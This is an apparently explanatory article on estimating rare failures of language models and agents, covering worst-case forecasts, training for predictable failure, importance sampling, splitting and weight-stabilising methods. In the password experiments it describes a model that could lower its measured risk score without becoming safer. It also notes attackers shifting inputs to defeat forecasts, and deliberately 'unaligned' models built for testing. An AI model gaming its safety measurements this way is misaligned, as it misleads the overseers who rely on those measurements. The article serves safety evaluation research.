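All of this assumes that the test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even if two distributions are almost identical by standard measures, their worst cases can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. A change in use too small for ordinary monitoring to detect could therefore invalidate the forecast. Attackers who adjust their queries to the model could cause such a change, and Jones and colleagues didn't test for this.

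### Training the model to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common inputs contains little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

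The danger is that a forecast that is too low also becomes accurate if the model gets worse. In an early version with one fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure on held-out inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a risk score and draws a new random split at every step.

They tested it in two artificial settings. In the first, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret, and 44 test prompts served to forecast the worst of 891. In the second, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and 96 layouts served to forecast the worst of 1,920. Both settings included a rare, dangerous kind of input that the small test would usually miss. The table shows how many times smaller each method made the squared forecast error on held-out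 data:

| Method | Password | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for an accurate forecast | about 60 | 14 |
| Training only to reduce risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Correcting the forecast afterwards, same model | below 6 | 6 |
| Training for an accurate forecast, then correcting it | about 75 | 52 |
| Training only to reduce risk, then correcting the forecast | below 6 | 26 |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it less than four times smaller. In the grid, ordinary training to reduce risk did just as well until the researchers added the correction.

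Lower risk also explains much of the password result. The highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, and training can make forecasts more accurate just by squeezing the scores together. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a harder version of the password game. The main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185, but after they rescaled the scores to undo the squeezing, the error was about five times larger than before training. They treat the rescaled figure as a diagnostic because other ways of correcting for the squeezing would give different values. Still, it suggests that the main method did little to straighten the tail and mostly made the model safer, which is valuable in itself.

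A gentler version limits how far training can move or compress the scores. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts, so the typical error roughly halved. Forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts, and by the same diagnostic, most of the gain didn't depend on compression. In each of those 40 sets, some prompts became riskier, although the constraint is meant to prevent this on the training data.

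How much training appears to change the model's ordinary behavior depends on which token is measured. In the first password experiment, the paper reports that the main method changed the model's output on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much as training only to reduce risk did. That comparison uses the first token (a word or word fragment) that the model generates, which only opens a block of private reasoning. At the first token of the actual reply, the main method's change was about half as large as that from training only to reduce risk. In early runs on the WildChat prompts, both kinds of training ruined the model's replies. Only the gentler version, with a penalty applied at the right token, kept them normal.

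Training also requires risk scores for many sets of inputs, each as large as the deployment it simulates. A developer who could do that once might be better off testing on all of those inputs, so the method makes most sense for someone who will later need many forecasts from small tests. The largest model that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have.

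A model may also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a trained model might reveal the password a few words later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. Other developers would need a similar check, using a measurement not used in training.

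### A test on reworded requests

Angell and colleagues made a forecast without fitting a line. They took 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each, or 7,725 queries, and estimated every query's elicitation probability. They then randomly assigned 30% of the queries to a test and 70% to a deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n deployment queries exceeds τ is

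1 − F(τ)^n.

The forecasts matched the results on the deployment queries well across a range of thresholds, but this forecasting task was much easier than Jones and colleagues' because the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test. If the wordings were split at random between the test and the deployment, as the description suggests, nearly every deployment request also appeared in the test in different words. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well the forecasts would work for new kinds of requests.

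The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst query in the test. F(τ) is 1 above the highest elicitation probability observed, so the forecast is zero for a deployment of any size. If none of about 2,300 test queries is above a threshold, the share of all queries above it could still be as high as 0.13% by the rule of three. A deployment with 5,400 queries would then have up to a 99.9% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues discuss extreme value theory but don't use its limiting distributions here. They suggest that their probability estimates, which take less compute than repeated sampling, could improve Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

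Their introduction says that test results can accurately predict both average harm and the worst case on unseen queries, but the experiment they describe covers only the worst case. As with losses, a few queries can dominate an average. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's elicitation probability from about one in 8 million to 28%. That wording adds as much to an average as 280,000 queries that each have a probability of one in a million.

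### Checking a forecast on held-out data

A forecast is reliable only if the evaluator has measured the ten highest probabilities accurately, the test includes every kind of query that could turn out worst, the scores stay close to a straight line out to the deployment size, and real use resembles the test. An evaluator can check some of these conditions by hiding part of the data. For example, if the evaluator has measured elicitation probabilities for 10,000 queries, they can draw 100 at random, forecast the highest score among the other 9,900, and compare the forecast with the true value. Repeating this for 200 random draws, as Schwarzer and Niekum did with their own data, shows how large the errors are and how often the forecast is too low.

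The evaluator can also use each draw to check forecasts for fewer queries. The highest of 9,900 scores tests the forecast for 9,900 queries, and the tenth-highest tests the forecast for 990, because it is about as rare as the highest of 990 scores. If the errors grow steadily in one direction as the number of queries increases, the tail is probably curved. If most forecasts are good but a few are far too low, the evaluator should look at which queries caused the misses, because they may belong to a rare kind that was missing from most of the small tests.

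Random draws can't reveal a kind of query that is missing from all 10,000. By the rule of three, such a kind could still make up 0.03% of use, or 300 queries in a deployment of a million. For a more demanding check, an evaluator can leave out a whole group, such as one language, topic or style of attack, and forecast its worst query from the rest. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test only from the mildest family of prompts in the password game and the deployment from the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error about doubled. An evaluator with deployment logs can also forecast each month's worst query from earlier months to test whether changes in use make the forecast less accurate.

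If the forecasts pass these checks, an evaluator can use the held-out errors to set a safety margin. If some forecasts were 1.5 orders of magnitude too low, the evaluator should allow for a worst-query risk about 30 times the forecast. In the invented example, that would raise the risk from 1.9% to nearly 60%, which could well change a decision to deploy.

If a forecast from 100 queries to 10,000 is accurate, that gives some support to a forecast from 10,000 to a million, although the trend may stop being linear at larger scales. Jones and colleagues never tested a deployment more than about a thousand times the size of the test, because measuring the true values for millions or billions of queries would have cost too much. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. An evaluator who has 10,000 scored queries and wants a forecast for ten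 billion must extrapolate by a factor of a million, which is ten thousand times the hundredfold range of the held-out check.

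## Sampling rare failures on purpose and reweighting them

Forecasting extrapolates from the few risky results that an ordinary test happens to contain. An evaluator who can alter the test or the model can instead make failures common in the sample, then reduce each one's weight in the average to match its real probability. Developers still mostly count the failures that occur in ordinary tests. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports one kind of failure in 0.0% of samples. By the rule of three, such a result only sets an upper limit on the failure rate.

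### Weighting failures back to their real frequency

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each result to recover the original probability. It can also make costly failures more common in the sample. Suppose that in the agent-task example, a failure loses the full value of whatever the task was handling, and the evaluator knows every task's value in advance. At α = 1.1, the values average $1,100. The evaluator draws tasks with probability proportional to their value, much as auditors do when they check invoices. A task worth $110,000 then comes up 100 times as often as it would in a random sample, so its loss is divided by 100 and adds $1,100 to the weighted total. A failure on any other task adds the same amount.

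The estimate is therefore $1,100 times the share of sampled tasks that fail. A test of 10,000 tasks would produce about 100 failures and usually give an expected loss between $9 and $13 per task. The true value is $11, and an ordinary test of that size typically gives about $4.90. The estimate is accurate despite the heavy tail because the evaluator knows the size of every possible loss beforehand, which is rarely true in practice.

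The general method works for any kind of output. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x and q(x) the probability that an altered version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Then

failure probability = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's answers, in which each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x). The evaluator samples n answers from the altered model, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. This estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

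Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one request once in 10,000 times, and its harmful answers take two forms, A and B:

| Answer | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 |
| Harmful, form A | 0.00009 | 0.45 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful, form B | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

About 50 of 100 answers from the altered model are harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, with a standard error of 10% of that estimate. Direct sampling would need a million answers to be as precise.

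An even better altered model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single answer would be enough to estimate it. But building this model requires knowing the failure probability, so in practice evaluators can only approximate the model.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting leaves the system unaltered and breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. If L₁ to L_K are increasing levels of severity, then

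P(severity ≥ L_K) = P(severity ≥ L₁) × P(severity ≥ L₂, given ≥ L₁) × … × P(severity ≥ L_K, given ≥ L_K₋₁).

At α = 1.1, one failure in about 25,000 costs more than $1 million. That probability is the product of the probabilities of four steps, from $100 to $1,000, then to $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, each about 8%. Suppose the damage builds up gradually, and the evaluator can save a run partway and continue it many times with different random choices. The evaluator starts with 1,000 failures, keeps the 80 or so that pass $1,000, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and repeats this at each later step. If the copies behaved like independent runs, the 4,000 runs across the four steps would estimate the probability with a standard error of about 22%. Direct counting would need about 540,000 failures to do as well. The actual error is larger because copies of the same run share a history.

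Splitting requires a measure of partial progress toward the failure. An agent that deletes a database with one command goes from no damage to $1 million in damage, with no intermediate stage at which to split. Uesato and colleagues similarly explained that they did not use splitting methods because their tests recorded only whether an agent had failed.

### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

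They instead trained a network to predict how likely an agent was to fail from a given starting situation. The final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents. They then ran tests mainly from the situations with high predicted risk. In simulated driving, this search found a collision in a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. In a simulation of a humanoid trying to stay standing, it found a failure in 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The paper reports median improvements of 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid.

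Those figures are for finding one failure. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, the method needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. The paper reports these as 14-fold and 34-fold reductions. They are smaller than the reductions for finding one failure because a search can stop at the first bad situation, but an estimate has to cover all of them.

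An estimate therefore shouldn't concentrate on the riskiest situations as strongly as a search does. If situation x has probability p(x) in normal use and failure probability f(x), the part of the estimate's variance that depends on the sampling is proportional to

Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x).

This is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). A situation that is 100 times as dangerous as another should get only ten times as much extra testing. The same square root appeared in the formula for stratified sampling.

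The method also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had no failures in random testing, so the results could not rank them. The version chosen with the guided test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

Uesato and colleagues argue from their results that their sampling covered the possible failures well, because neglecting one kind would have made the estimates vary wildly. That is convincing for these two simulations, where they had reference rates from 5 million and 20 million random episodes. An evaluator without such a reference couldn't treat stable estimates as evidence of good coverage, because a kind of failure that never appears in the sample doesn't add to the observed variation. They suggest running a random test alongside the guided one, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the random test's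 result if it finds several failures.

For language models, Angell and colleagues matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples from an altered model. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but makes the weights on those answers less even, so they used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the model. The method also worked for ordinary questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it helped most when such answers were rarest.

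The comparison is least reliable for the rarest failures. It left out requests with no failures in the direct sample, and a request with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing none in 10,000 answers. When such a request stays in the comparison, the failure rate in its direct sample is too high by about 58% on average. For one request, the estimate from the altered model was 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check with any practical direct sample.

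### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Researchers who do have reliable reference values still need a rule for scoring the estimates. Squared error is useless for this purpose, because a method that always returned zero would have an almost perfect score on one-in-a-billion events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that depends mainly on the ratio between the estimate P̂ and the true probability P:

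score = P^(a − 2) × ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, with t running from P to P̂.

Lower scores are better. The score is proper, so evaluators can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their honest best estimate. The number a sets how heavily overestimates are penalized relative to underestimates. If ε is negligible, the penalty at a = 1.5 is 2.96 for both a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate. At a = 2, it is 1.4 for the overestimate and 6.7 for the underestimate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, but it also determines how large that penalty is, which at a = 2 is roughly P/ε.

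They used this score to compare four methods on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. In each event, a random input made one particular token a model's top prediction. Two methods based on importance sampling often found no such input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. A third method never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events. The fourth was a form of splitting that worked on the model's internal activations. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

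The ranking depended on how errors were weighted. With errors in both directions weighted equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that overestimated did better. That doesn't necessarily make it the better choice for a cautious evaluator, who could instead multiply the splitting estimate by a safety factor. The models had only one, two or four layers, so the result is weak evidence of how these methods would rank on a commercial chatbot.

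### Three methods from autumn 2026

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to splitting that doesn't require altering the model. The original model writes many answers at once, and at intervals the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from crowded groups. If a group with total weight W ends up with n answers, each gets a weight of W/n, which keeps the group's total weight the same and the estimate unbiased.

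Reichherzer and colleagues sample from an altered model and measure the failure rate and how quickly it falls as the alteration gets weaker. They use these measurements to extrapolate back to the original model, and reweight the same failures as a cross-check. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling with an altered model. They adjust this model repeatedly to make the chosen event more common while trying to keep the weights even.

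| Method | Models | Events | Rarest probability | Answers per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Toxic stories, harmful requests | 1 in 80,000 in the main example | 14,336 or 1,024 |
| Amplification (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Insecure code | About 1 in 100,000 | 1,024, plus unlabelled samples |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 2.6B | More than 300 checkable events, such as the presence of particular tokens | 1 in a billion | 128 on GPT-2 |

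Iterative unalignment had the largest reported gain. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation needed to prepare the altered model. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of its estimates were on average within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. These events were easy to verify but mostly harmless, and the models were small.

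Weighted ensembles had a much smaller advantage. In the main example, the reference probability of a toxic story was 12.4 per million. Forty runs of one of the best versions averaged 12.9 per million, with a standard deviation of 20 per million, so a single run could easily be off by more than the probability itself. This version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and a version guided only by the toxicity score was less than half as efficient.

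Liu and colleagues also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this example and found a standard deviation of 37 per million. Direct sampling with the same number of answers would give about 29 per million, so by this measure the altered model was worse than no alteration, though this is one prompt on a tiny model. The paper also reports that the forty-run averages were 4% off for the ensemble and 35% off for the altered model. With forty runs, chance errors of 26% and 47% would be normal, so these figures don't show which method is more accurate.

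The methods differed more clearly when the researchers lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure and reused the old samples. The true rate rose from about 44 to 289 per million. The altered model's estimate was 58% too low because that model had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted. The ensembles' estimates were off by 1% to 14%. An evaluator who expects the definition of harm to change may therefore prefer weighted ensembles, even if they save few samples at first.

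### One sample decides the estimate again

Reweighting can bring back the problem it is meant to solve, which is an estimate that depends heavily on rare samples. Suppose the altered chatbot gives harmful answers half the time, but nearly all of them have form B. Form A makes up 90% of the original chatbot's harmful answers, but the altered chatbot produces it with a probability of only 0.001. The weights are then 0.00002 for form B and 0.09 for form A.

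A sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no answer of form A. The estimate is then about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. In another 9% of samples, form A appears once and adds 0.09/100 = 0.0009, which makes the estimate nine times the true value. These errors average out over many samples, as they do for the agent with α = 1.1, but almost no single estimate is close to the true value.

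Reichherzer and colleagues observed both errors when a model wrote whole functions instead of short expressions. In one task, the failures in the altered sample shared no program with the original model's known failures. The reweighted estimate was about 1.3% of the true failure rate, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate. In another task, one rare failure appeared once and made the estimate 11 times too high. When the altered sample covered at least 90% of the original failures, the reweighted estimates were within 37% of the true value.

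Extrapolation avoided the largest errors, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three. It did worse than reweighting when coverage was nearly complete, and one of its estimates was five times too high. An evaluator can't measure coverage without a large direct sample, but a wide gap between the two estimates suggests that one of them is wrong.

Longer outputs make the weights less even, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. Yang and colleagues note that small discrepancies at each token can accumulate into heavy-tailed weights. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the tokens are independent. Over 400 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation, σ, of 0.1 × √400 = 2. If the weights are lognormal, n samples are equivalent to about n/e^(σ²) equally weighted ones, so 1,000 answers are equivalent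 to about 18. Over 1,600 tokens, a length that agents often far exceed, σ is 4 and even a million answers are equivalent to less than one.

### Truncated and smoothed weights

The two standard remedies for uneven weights are capping them and modelling their tail. In 2008, Ionides proposed truncated importance sampling, which caps every weight at √S times the average weight, where S is the number of samples. The cap rises as the sample grows, so the bias shrinks toward zero.

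Vehtari and colleagues' Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights, either the top fifth or the top 3√S, whichever is fewer, where S is the number of samples. It then replaces those weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capping each at the largest original weight.

The losses in the agent-task example can stand in for a set of weights, which allows a direct comparison. These are the calculated results if truncation uses the true mean to set its cap and smoothing fits the tail perfectly, before its final limit at the largest observed weight:

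| Estimate of the mean | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated, 100 samples | $263 | $475 |
| Smoothed, 100 samples | $269 | $498 |
| Truncated, 10,000 samples | $288 | $604 |
| Smoothed, 10,000 samples | $293 | $704 |
| True mean | $300 | $1,100 |

Smoothing has less bias in every case. This agrees with Vehtari and colleagues, who report that it performed better in their tests than existing ways of stabilising weights. Truncation still does well for such a simple rule. With 100 samples, its typical error is about $50 at α = 1.5 and $635 at α = 1.1, compared with $50 and $587 for the best possible cap. Finding that cap requires knowing α, which Ionides's rule doesn't need.

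Neither method comes close to $1,100 at α = 1.1, even though the smoothed version uses the correct tail. With 100 samples, smoothing replaces the largest weight with the value that one weight in 200 exceeds, and adds nothing for rarer, larger weights. The smoothed estimate is always finite, but it is still too low when the tail is very heavy. The peaks-over-threshold formula includes those larger weights, but it can give an infinite mean.

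The fitted shape also serves as a warning. Vehtari and colleagues call it k̂, and it estimates the same quantity as ξ, or 1/α. Below 0.5 the weights have a finite variance, and up to about 0.7 the smoothed estimate is usually reliable. The milder agent's losses have a shape of 0.67, just within the limit, and the other agent's have 0.91. A refinement for smaller samples requires

k̂ < 1 − 1/log₁₀ S, or S > 10^(1/(1 − k̂)).

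This rule requires 1,000 samples when α = 1.5 and 100 billion when α = 1.1. With 100 samples, k̂ is itself uncertain, because estimating it from the 20 largest weights gives a standard error of about 0.37 when α = 1.5.

The diagnostic can only use the weights in the sample. In the chatbot example, a sample without form A contains about 50 harmful answers with identical weights, so nothing suggests a heavy tail. The effective sample size of these failures, (Σw)²/Σw², is 50, the best possible value. Another check is whether the weights of all answers, including the safe ones, average 1. But form A contributes only 0.00009 to that average, so its absence would go unnoticed.

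### Judge errors and the risks of causing failures

Making failures common doesn't solve the problem of judges that flag safe answers. With the first altered chatbot, safe answers have a weight of about 2 and harmful ones 0.0002. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a sample of 100, it adds 2/100 = 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true failure rate. A judge that flags one safe answer in 1,000 would make this error in about 5% of such samples. Averaged over many samples, the false flags would add 0.001, the same as in direct sampling. But having people read every flagged answer takes much less work here, because there are only about 50, and any wrongly flagged one stands out by its large weight.

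The method is also of little use to an outside evaluator who can only send messages to a chatbot, because calculating the weights requires the original model's probability for every answer. Angell and colleagues also needed access to the model's parameters, and they tested only single replies from models without separate reasoning. They kept the requests fixed, so their estimates don't cover other kinds of request.

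An agent's failures can do damage during testing. An altered agent that deletes files in half of its runs should therefore work only on copies of the data, with simulated accounts and no access to the live internet. This isolation can change the agent's behaviour, and the weights don't correct for that because they account only for the difference between the altered and original models.

The altered model is also a hazard. Reichherzer and colleagues argue that anyone able to use their method already has the less safe of the two models it compares. That is reasonable for the openly available model they tested, but a company with a closed model might have to create an unsafe version that didn't exist before, then keep it from being stolen or deployed by mistake.
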